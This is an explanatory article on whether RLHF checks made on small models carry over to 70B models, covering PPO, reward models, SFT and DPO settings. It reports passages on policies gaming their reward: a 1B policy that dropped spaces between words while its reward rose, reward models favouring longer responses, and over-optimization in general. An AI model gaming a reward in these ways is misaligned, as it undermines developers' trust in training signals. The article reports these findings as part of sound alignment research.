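# Scaling an RLHF pipeline from 0.5B to 70B parameters: which small-model checks carry over and what tends to break

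## The RLHF pipeline and four meanings of "transfer"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, but a model that does this well may still answer questions badly. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained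 this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without RLHF.

RLHF training is easy to get wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) reports repeated failed runs, strong sensitivity to settings, and trial and error expensive enough to deter researchers. Many teams therefore build and debug on a model of about half a billion parameters (0.5B), then run the same pipeline on models of 7 to 70 billion (7B to 70B), hoping that the small model's results will "transfer". That word covers four different claims, and telling them apart requires knowing what the pipeline computes.

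### The three stages

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write example responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in the InstructGPT work), and the model is trained to reproduce them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains why demonstrations alone have limits: good ones are expensive, qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct response, and most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. One copy of the SFT model then becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning will improve. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, which is used to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

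The second stage produces the reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually take the SFT model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single score, and train it on pairs in which a person preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for the same prompt $x$. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability of preferring one item depends only on the difference between two hidden scores. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

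$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference inside the brackets, called the margin, is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The formula turns the margin into a probability, takes its logarithm, averages over all pairs and changes the sign. At a margin of 0, the reward model gives each response a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 2, it gives the human choice a probability of 88%, and the loss falls to 0.13. At a margin of −2, it gives the rejected response that 88%, and the loss is 2.13.

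The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 from one reward model therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 3 from another. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) subtracted each reward model's average score on held-out data from its scores before comparing models of different sizes. A team comparing 0.5B and 7B reward curves has to make at least this correction.

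In the third stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity it raises is the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty for this divergence. Software estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens. If the policy gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, that token contributes log 2, or 0.69 nats, and at $\beta = 0.05$ it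 reduces the response's reward by 0.035 points. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Far from that text, over-optimization is likely, meaning the score still rises while true quality falls.

PPO takes several small steps on each batch of responses, and it limits each step by means of the importance ratio. For the token $a_t$ that follows the text so far, $s_t$, the ratio is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

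$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

On the first pass over a batch the two policies are identical and every ratio should equal 1. This gives an exact test of the code. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because with dropout the same weights give the same token two different probabilities and the test fails. The clipped objective of PPO, which training makes large, is

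$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[J_t\right], \qquad J_t = \begin{cases} A_t \cdot \min(\rho_t,\ 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t \ge 0 \\ A_t \cdot \max(\rho_t,\ 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

The advantage $A_t$ is positive if the token turned out better than expected and negative if it turned out worse. The clip range $\varepsilon$ is commonly set to 0.2, which means the objective stops improving once a good token's probability has grown by 20% or a bad token's has dropped by 20%. Clipping does not limit the correction when a good token has become less likely or a bad token more likely.

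A fourth model, the critic, supplies the expectation in "better than expected" by reading a partial response and predicting the reward still to come. Without it, every token in a response would share the credit or blame for one final score, and the signal would be very noisy. A trainer could judge a token by the real final reward, which is right on average but varies a great deal from one response to the next. It could instead use only the change in the critic's prediction one token later (the "surprise"), which is steadier but inherits all the critic's mistakes. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two by adding up the surprises at this token and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step. Huang and colleagues used a factor of 0.95, so a surprise fourteen tokens later counts about half as much as an immediate one.

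### One prompt through four models

Huang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and one of their examples illustrates the parts of the pipeline. In the post, a 22-year-old who has lived with his girlfriend for a short while cannot stop thinking about a friend and asks how to get someone out of his head.

The policy takes the post and samples a summary of up to 53 tokens, which the software truncates at the end-of-text token. The reward model takes the post and summary together and outputs a score at that token. If the policy never produced the token, the summary gets a score of −1. For one post, a 6.9B reward model scored the summary from a 1B policy after PPO at 2.87, the human-written summary at −1.66, and the SFT model's summary at −3.42.

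The reference model computes the probability it would have given to each token in the policy's summary. The software uses these probabilities to compute a small penalty or credit for each token, called the KL term. The critic predicts at every token how the summary will score. Each token's reward is its KL term, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. GAE turns the rewards and predictions into advantages, PPO uses the advantages to update the policy, and the critic trains towards the returns that followed. The reward model and reference model don't change.

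The four models also have to fit in memory. In *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, Lambert estimates that a 7B model takes about 14 GB in 16-bit numbers, so four take about 56 GB, before counting the optimizer's data. By the same arithmetic, four 0.5B models take 4 GB and four 70B models take 560 GB, so the small pipeline fits on one GPU and the large one has to run on many.

### Variants of the pipeline

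GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a variant of PPO that doesn't use a critic. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The two successful responses have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards provide no training signal. On hard prompts, this may happen to a 0.5B policy far more often than to a 70B one.

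A verifiable reward comes from a program instead of a reward model. In *RePO* (2025), a checker for mathematical answers gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The choice of algorithm is independent of the reward's source, although people often associate GRPO with verifiable rewards and PPO with learned ones. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO with a learned reward model, while *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) uses PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. The reward's source matters more for transfer than the algorithm does, because a run with a verifiable reward can test PPO's code and stability at 32B but not how a learned reward model behaves at that size.

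LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank-16 LoRA adds two thin matrices with about 131,000 entries in total. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) trained only LoRA matrices and the critic's output layer in its PPO run. A small run that trains all the weights and a large run that uses LoRA therefore differ in training method as well as size.

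In a mixture of experts (MoE), a small router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The total parameter count is therefore a poor measure of the computation per token, and the router's choices can also change during training.

### Four claims in one word

The case for trusting a 0.5B run has four premises, one for each thing that "transfer" can mean.

1. **Correct code.** The pipeline computed what its developers intended at 0.5B, and it will do so at 70B.
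2. **Settings.** The learning rate, batch size, KL coefficient and clip range that worked at 0.5B will work at 70B.
3. **Gain.** RLHF improved the 0.5B model over its SFT starting point, and it will improve the 70B model by a similar amount.
4. **Failures.** The problems that appeared at 0.5B, which the team has fixed, are all the problems there will be.

A recipe can transfer in one of these senses and not in another. Huang and colleagues ran one pipeline with one learning rate on models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B, with four random seeds. In two of the 1B runs the policy drifted far from the reference model, with KL divergences of around 50 and 85. Both runs reached a higher total reward $R$, which includes the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to leave out the spaces between words. At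 6.9B the best model won nearly 80% of the comparisons. The optimizer worked in those two 1B runs but the gain did not appear, so a team that judged the recipe by either of them would have rejected settings that worked well at 6.9B.

One problem with the premise about code is that wrong code often trains without raising an error. Lambert lists mistakes of this kind: including the prompt's tokens in the loss, attaching a reward to the wrong position, and using old probabilities in place of current ones. Bai and colleagues recall that researchers fine-tuning GPT-2 accidentally flipped a sign and got a model that optimized for negative sentiment. Another problem is that the code at 70B is partly different. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that splitting the model's weights across processors slowed generation by a factor of about 20, until the engineers gathered the weights on each machine before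 generating. A 0.5B run on one processor never executes such steps. It also may not encounter training-inference mismatch, in which the generation and training software give different probabilities for the same weights and text.

The premise about settings has reasonable support from outside RLHF. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes "learning rate transfer", in which the best learning rate for a small proxy model also suits a large one if the network is parameterized so that its activations and their updates do not depend on its width. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) cites a successful case from 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters, but adds that transfer is not guaranteed for batch size and training length. That experiment also concerned pretraining. PPO has a setting that ordinary training lacks, the KL coefficient $\beta$,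 and its value changes with model size. *Llama 2* used 0.01 for its 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for its 34B and 70B models. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that the best value depends on the reward model. With a 13B reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as the coefficient shrank, while with a 70B one it held up better at smaller values. Some dependence is expected because $\beta$ weights KL divergence, measured in nats, against reward, which has no fixed unit.

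Studies disagree on whether the gain from RLHF grows or shrinks with model size. With a fixed 32B reward model, *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that the average improvement fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9B to 200B, which suggests that a small run overestimates the gain at larger sizes. Bai and colleagues found nearly the opposite on standard language tests given without examples. RLHF lowered the scores of their small models and raised those of their 13B and 52B models, and they warn in a footnote against extrapolating from work on small models alone. Both findings may be right, since the two studies measured different things over different ranges of model size. Neither supports expecting the gain measured at 0.5B to be the same at 70B.

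Scaling up can introduce new failures that a 0.5B run cannot reveal, because they depend on abilities the small model lacks. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) studied RLHF models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained with the same human feedback data. The ability to reduce bias on request appeared only at 22B and above, and it led to a new failure. When told not to consider race in a test about admitting students to a law school course, and prompted to reason first, the 175B model favoured Black students by 7%. Some failures do not grow with the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found about the same amount of over-optimization in larger policies as in smaller ones. Others depend on the reward model's size. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RLHF with a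 7B reward model tended to raise the score by making responses longer, whereas response length stayed much more stable with a 72B reward model.

### What the published runs cover

No published study appears to use the same PPO recipe with a learned reward model from 0.5B to 70B parameters, though three come close over part of that range.

| Study | Policy sizes | The same at every size | Different between sizes |
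|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Seven, 13M to 52B | KL coefficient 0.001, clip range 0.2 | Learning rate, set at a hundredth of the pretraining rate |
| Huang and colleagues | 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | Learning rate, KL coefficient 0.05, clip range 0.2 | Reward model, which grew with the policy |
| *Llama 2* | 7B, 13B, 34B, 70B | Learning rate, batch size, clip range 0.2 | KL coefficient; smaller models also trained on the 70B model's samples |

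The series by Bai and colleagues is the closest to the ideal experiment, since its model sizes range from below 0.5B to not far short of 70B. Its policies started from context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a fixed prompt about good conduct preceded every conversation, so the series has no SFT stage to test. Its small models were also harder to keep stable. Bai and colleagues suspect this was because 52B models had written nearly all the responses that people compared, so text from much smaller models differed from the text the reward models were trained on. A team that trains its 0.5B policy against a reward model built on a large model's outputs may see the same instability and end up debugging a problem that its 70B run does not have.

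## How much SFT and PPO improve small and large models

Whether a gain measured at 0.5B reappears at 70B depends partly on which stage of the pipeline produced it. Let $q(M)$ be the average quality of model $M$'s responses to held-out prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in training. The two gains are then

$$\Delta_{\text{SFT}} = q(\text{SFT model}) - q(\text{starting model}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{PPO}} = q(\text{PPO model}) - q(\text{SFT model})$$

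The first of these is the SFT effect. A team that compares only its final policy with the starting model measures the combined effect of SFT and PPO. It may then credit PPO with an improvement that came from SFT, or miss that SFT made the model worse and PPO then repaired the damage.

Quality can be measured as accuracy or as a rating calculated from pairwise comparisons. Win rates can't be added across training stages. If the SFT model beats the starting model 70% of the time and the PPO model beats the SFT model 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the PPO model beats the starting model 84% of the time. The odds multiply (2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44 to 1), so their logarithms add. Differences in Elo ratings are these logarithms on another scale, where a 100-point lead means a 64% win rate.

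### What SFT changes

The SFT loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the example responses, so it measures how well the model predicts one particular answer to each prompt, rather than how much SFT has improved the model's own answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on held-out examples rose after the first epoch, but reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving, so the team chose its final SFT models by reward-model score. One likely reason is that a model can become overconfident about exact wording, which raises the loss sharply, and still write good answers.

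Learning when to stop is a real but narrow improvement. When Huang and colleagues gave the pretrained model the Reddit post about getting a friend out of one's head, it rambled, repeating "You're in a relationship with someone who is not a good fit for you" with small variations until it reached the length limit. The 6.9B reward model scored this response at −6.72, 3.3 points below the SFT model's summary. This gap isn't a clear measure of SFT's effect, because the reward model had learned to score text only at the end-of-text token, which the pretrained model never wrote. A token-by-token comparison suggests a smaller change. Most of the tokens in the fine-tuned models' summaries were the ones the pretrained model ranked most likely, and the differences were mainly at the beginning and the end. Huang and colleagues infer that the ability to summarize comes mostly from pretraining.

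Giving the starting model a good prompt is one way to separate format from quality. Human raters preferred the 175B InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but preferred it to GPT-3 with a few well-chosen examples in the prompt in only 71%. The better prompt cut InstructGPT's advantage in log-odds from 1.73 to 0.90, or by nearly half, without any training.

Before PPO starts, a team should have at least these four measurements:

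| Measurement | How to take it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Average the loss over response tokens only, on examples kept out of training | Whether the model is learning the examples at all |
| Win rate against the starting model | Give each model its own best prompt format, and randomize the order in which the judge reads the two responses | The SFT effect |
| Truncation | Count the training examples and the generated responses that the length limit cuts off | Examples that lost their endings and so can't teach the model to stop |
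| Stopping | Count the responses that finish with the end-of-text token, and compare their lengths with the examples | A masking error, or a change in length that could pass for quality |

The stopping test catches a common bug. Many programs pad short examples with the end-of-text token and then exclude all padding from the loss. This also excludes the real end of each response, and Huang and colleagues warn that the resulting model often continues without stopping. They used a separate padding token instead. The error is in the data processing, so a 0.5B run exposes it as well as a 70B run would if both use the same tokenizer and masking code. Of the four measurements, the win rate gives the least assurance about the larger model.

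### When SFT makes a model worse

SFT moves a model towards its example responses, good or bad, because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces their whole distribution, including their errors, length and tone. A model that has only been pretrained answers questions so poorly that almost any competent examples help. An instruction-tuned model has already been through SFT and often preference training, perhaps on better data than the team has. If its own answers are better than the new examples, SFT will lower their quality even as the loss falls. Changing the prompt format can make this worse, because the model was trained on the old one.

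Direct tests of this are hard to find, but in one 0.5B project the starting model beat both its SFT and PPO versions. By contrast, in *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS* (2025), SFT on data built with the help of several open models improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all three chat benchmarks, though by less than it improved 8B and 9B models. The training examples were presumably better than what the 3B model wrote unaided.

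Large models also do better when their SFT examples resemble the prompts they will be used on. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, from T0, two collections of public language tasks. On customers' prompts, both models did worse than the SFT model trained on about 13,000 prompts that were closer to customers' requests, and about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt. Classification and question answering dominate collections like FLAN and T0 but made up about 18% of what customers asked for.

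A 0.5B test is therefore weak evidence of how SFT will affect a 70B model if one run starts from an instruction-tuned model and the other from a pretrained one. SFT could improve one and make the other worse for reasons unrelated to size.

### Gains that grew with the model

The InstructGPT paper is the usual historical evidence that RLHF helps at every size. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B, and at all three sizes raters ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a good prompt, then the SFT model, then the PPO model. All three PPO policies were trained with the same 6B reward model, partly because training a 175B reward model could be unstable. Raters also preferred the 1.3B PPO model to 175B GPT-3. This shows that the gain at 1.3B was large, but not whether the gain at 175B was larger or smaller, because the 175B model in that comparison had no SFT or PPO. At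 least one result changed sign with size. The PPO models were generally more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but the 1.3B version was slightly less truthful.

Huang and colleagues ran the cleanest open experiment with a learned reward model. They used pretrained Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters, and gave each one epoch of SFT on 116,722 posts with human-written summaries. They trained each reward model for one epoch on 92,858 comparisons, then ran PPO for a million episodes, or about eight and a half passes through the posts. Larger SFT models produced summaries that overlapped more with the human ones, larger reward models predicted preferences more accurately, and larger PPO models won more of the comparisons that GPT-3.5 judged.

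These results may overstate how much the gain from PPO grows with model size, for two reasons. First, a win rate against human-written summaries measures how good the final model is, and the SFT models also improved with size, so part of the rise was there before PPO began. Second, the reward model grew with the policy. The 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance, while the 2.8B and 6.9B reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. The 1B policy was trained with a reward model that tended to disagree with the judge, so its weak results may have had little to do with its own size.

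Length may also contribute to the gain. The PPO summaries were generally longer than the SFT ones, and longer summaries won more often. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the PPO models still beat the SFT models in every length group. PPO did improve these models, but raw win rates overstate the improvement.

### Gains that shrank with the model

*Does RLHF Scale?*, by Hou, Du and colleagues, compares GLM policies of 9B, about 32B and about 200B parameters while holding the reward model fixed. The reward model was learned, but for mathematics and programming it trained on labels of correct and incorrect answers as well as on preferences, so the setup falls between ordinary RLHF and training with verifiable rewards. With a 32B reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points as the policy grew, measured across MATH (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench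 (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The gain also shrank with a 200B reward model, which suggests that the 32B reward model wasn't simply too small for the largest policy.

*Does RLHF Scale?* suggests that inaccurate rewards add noise to training. A simpler possibility is that the large policies had less room to improve, but a rough check against the published scores suggests that this explains only part of the fall in gains. The 9B SFT model averaged 32.3% on the three tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200B model would have had to start at about 71% for its gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share, which seems high for a 2024 model on GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

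The study also compared PPO with GRPO, using the 9B policy. The SFT model averaged 50.7 across MATH, GPQA, LiveCodeBench, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), and scored 71.4 on MMLU alone.

| Responses per prompt | Reward model | PPO, average | GRPO, average | PPO, MMLU | GRPO, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9B | 52.3 | 52.0 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
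| 4 | 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 | 70.4 | 72.0 |
| 16 | 9B | 53.0 | 53.1 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| 16 | 32B | 53.6 | 53.9 | 69.4 | 71.4 |

Choosing between PPO and GRPO changed the average by at most 0.3 points, whereas the larger reward model added between 0.6 and 1.6. GRPO was less stable and needed an extra step that multiplied negative rewards by a constant below 1. It also moved the policy further from the reference model and lengthened responses more. A team that switches from PPO to GRPO between its small and large runs might see a similar gain, but its KL and length curves would probably differ. This comparison covers only one policy size, so it doesn't show whether the two algorithms would perform similarly at 70B.

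The larger reward model did not help on every test. On AlignBench, which tests general chat in Chinese, policies trained with the 9B reward model did better than those trained with the 32B one. Most of the improvement on reasoning tasks came early in training. After that, the reward kept rising but the test scores barely moved.

### Why the two studies can both be right

| | Huang and colleagues | *Does RLHF Scale?* |
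|---|---|---|
| Policy sizes | 1B to 6.9B | 9B to about 200B |
| Task | Summarizing Reddit posts | Mathematics, programming and science questions |
| Reward model | As large as the policy | The same for every policy |
| Measure | Win rate against human-written summaries, with GPT-3.5 as judge | Points of accuracy gained over the SFT model |
| As the policy grows | Win rate rises | Gain falls |

The two size ranges don't overlap, so the gain could rise up to some size and then fall. The tasks also differ in what PPO has to do. A model that can already summarize mainly needs to learn which summaries people like, whereas one that can't solve an equation needs an ability that a preference score may not supply. Averaging the two results into a forecast for 70B would be a mistake.

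The reward model may be the most important difference, because Bai and colleagues ran both designs on the same data. In one set of runs, all seven policies trained against the same 52B reward model. The reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the lines for different sizes were roughly parallel:

$$r \approx r_0 + k\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

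Here $r_0$ depends on policy size, but $k$ hardly does. In the other set, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, and the policies with small reward models eventually scored poorly under the 52B reward model. This fits the suspicion that some of the growth Huang and colleagues saw came from their reward models.

In the same work, crowdworkers' comparisons of the models produced ratings before and after RLHF that formed roughly parallel lines across model sizes, so the gain was about the same for small and large models. The published evidence on open-ended tasks is therefore compatible with a steady gain if the reward model is good enough, while the evidence on reasoning tasks suggests a shrinking one. A 0.5B run with a 0.5B reward model may show a smaller gain than either set of evidence suggests.

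### The cost to general ability

RLHF can also make a model worse at tasks it did not train on, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Bai and colleagues found this loss in their small models, using seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. Without worked examples in the prompt, the 13B and 52B models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which asks factual questions. With examples, their average scores stayed about the same. Among models fine-tuned on Python code, RLHF similarly lowered the small models' programming scores and raised the large models', even though the preference data contained hardly any code.

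Bai and colleagues think larger models may lose less because they forget less of their earlier training during fine-tuning. They caution that their multiple-choice format listed the options in the prompt, which helped large models and hurt small ones, so it may have exaggerated the difference between them. They add that the preference data, written mostly by 52B models, may have put the small policies at a disadvantage here.

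Other work shows that factors besides model size affect how PPO changes test scores. Ouyang and colleagues saw losses on several public tests after PPO and reduced them by adding ordinary pretraining text to the PPO updates. This adds the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$ to the objective, where $x$ is pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Raising the KL coefficient instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on two reading tests. In the GRPO comparison above, PPO with the 32B reward model and 16 responses per prompt lowered the 9B policy's MMLU score by 2 points but raised its average score. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that as PPO training continued, scores kept rising on AlpacaEval, a chat test that a language model judges, but fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as word limits.

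A drop in general ability at 0.5B is thus weak evidence of either a bug or a similar drop at 70B. Bai and colleagues would have expected the drop in a model that small. However, small models now receive much more pretraining than they did in 2022, so the size at which the drop disappears may have changed.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, found that modest interventions helped more as model size increased and did not compromise the performance of large models.

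### One preference recipe at several sizes

Much of the recent evidence across sizes comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats the policy's own probabilities as a score,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and puts this score into the same loss that reward models use. It has no critic and generates no responses during training, so it can show how preference training depends on size but not whether PPO will be stable.

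Training recipes usually change as models grow. *Olmo 3* (2025) used the same $\beta$ and batch size for its 7B and 32B reasoning models but tuned the learning rate and amount of data, ending with 150,000 preference pairs at 7B and 200,000 at 32B. More training improved performance up to a point that depended on the task, then reduced it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained 8B and 70B Llama models with $\beta = 0.05$. In one scenario, the 70B model began ending its responses by counting upwards or repeating itself, until the researchers raised $\beta$ to 0.2. They kept $\beta$ at 0.05 for the 8B model, so checking whether its responses ended properly would not have warned them about the problem at 70B.

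A choice of training data may carry over to a large model better than a setting does. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used a small model to select difficult prompts, trained a large model on them with reinforcement learning, and reports a significant improvement. Using more prompts made the results worse. The rewards came from answer checkers and a reward model that writes out its judgments, so the result is weaker evidence for a pipeline whose only reward is a learned score.

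The most detailed comparison is also the most discouraging for using small models as proxies. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) applied SFT and then DPO to Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B, with at least the same nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ at every size. At 4B, DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 Elo points, a win rate of 73%. But the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, and the worst ended below the SFT model. The best setting at 1.7B was the worst of the nine at 4B on the paper's combined score. A team that reused it at 4B would have wrongly concluded that the gain from DPO disappears with size, when the problem was the setting.

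Each setting had a single training seed, so some of these differences may be noise. Mahadik and colleagues had two language models judge the chat responses. From 1.7B upwards, the judges ranked the nine settings almost identically, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6B, the size most relevant to a team working with 0.5B models, the correlation was −0.27, and the judges picked different settings as best. The responses at that size may have differed too little for the judges to tell them apart.

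## Reward-model accuracy and margin: what they show and what they miss

PPO improves a policy only as far as the reward model's scores track real quality, so teams test the reward model before they train against it. They usually measure its accuracy and average margin on preference pairs kept out of training. Both take little compute at 0.5B, and a very low accuracy is a useful warning of mistakes in the setup. When the *Nemotron-Cascade* team built a reward model on Qwen3-14B in its "thinking" mode, it scored 46% on RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs on which guessing scores about 50%. Switching off the thinking mode raised the score to 92%. A good score is harder to interpret, because other models wrote the responses in the test pairs, and PPO will apply the reward model to the policy's own responses.

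### Accuracy, margin, calibration and variance

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. If $m_i$ is the margin on pair $i$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[m_i > 0]$$

For an accuracy of $a$ measured on $n$ pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about $\pm 1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For 72% on 1,900 pairs this is ±2 points, so a reward model at 73% isn't clearly better than one at 72%. Testing both on the same pairs reduces the uncertainty. If they disagree on 200 of the 1,900 pairs and one is right on 115 of those, its lead is 1.6 points, with an interval of about ±1.5. These formulas assume independent pairs, and ten pairs from one prompt carry less information than ten pairs from ten prompts.

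Disagreement among people also limits how accurate a reward model can be. If 62% of people prefer one response, even the best possible reward model will match a randomly chosen person only 62% of the time.

The margin also shows how confident the reward model is. A margin of 0.5, for example, means a predicted preference of 62%. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to both scores leaves the margin unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. A reward model could therefore score every answer about cooking near 4 and every answer about law near 1 and still rank every pair correctly. So if the average score rises after a change of prompts, the policy may not have improved.

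Doubling a reward model's scores leaves its accuracy the same and doubles every margin. It also changes the best policy in the same way as halving the KL coefficient $\beta$, since $2r - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is twice $r - \tfrac{\beta}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. A 7B reward model whose margins are twice those of a 0.5B one needs a different $\beta$ for that reason alone.

A large average margin can hide confident mistakes. Suppose two reward models judge the same ten pairs:

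| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the 8 pairs it gets right | 1 | 3 |
| Margin on the 2 pairs it gets wrong | −0.5 | −4 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average margin | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Average loss | 0.45 | 0.84 |

B's average margin is more than twice as large, but on its two mistakes it gives the response humans preferred a probability below 2%. PPO optimizes for high scores, so bad responses with very high scores do the most damage. Both a histogram of margins and the loss would reveal B's mistakes.

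Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities match how often the reward model is right. Among pairs where it gives one response an 88% chance, people should choose that response about 88% of the time. B's average confidence is 96% and its accuracy is 80%, so it is overconfident. A is slightly underconfident, at 71%. A common summary sorts the pairs into groups by confidence and averages the gaps,

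$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\,\big|$$

where $n_g$ is the number of pairs in group $g$. Dividing all of B's scores by 4 lowers its loss to 0.57 without changing its accuracy. The loss is still higher than A's, because rescaling can't change which pairs B gets most wrong.

Reward variance is the spread of scores among one policy's own responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two responses sampled independently:

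$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose two reward models score the same four responses to one prompt, listed from worst to best. The first gives scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which rank all six pairs correctly and have a variance of 0.0125. The second gives 1, 2, 4 and 3, which rank one pair wrong, for an accuracy of 83%, but have a variance of 1.25, a hundred times larger. These variances are comparable only if both reward models use the same scale, for example after a team rescales each to a standard deviation of 1 over the same broad set of responses. Even then, a reward model can have a low variance across the policy's responses to a prompt if most of its range separates good answers from gibberish that the policy never writes.

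### Accurate reward models that train a policy slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, asked why accuracy predicts the results of RLHF so poorly. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, learn from differences in score among the policy's responses, so they learn slowly when all the likely responses score almost the same. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the reward model's score and the gold reward (the trusted measure of quality).

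Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one if it scores one very good response far above everything else. The proof assumes exact gradients, tiny steps and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible response, so experiments were needed to find out whether anything similar happens in real language models.

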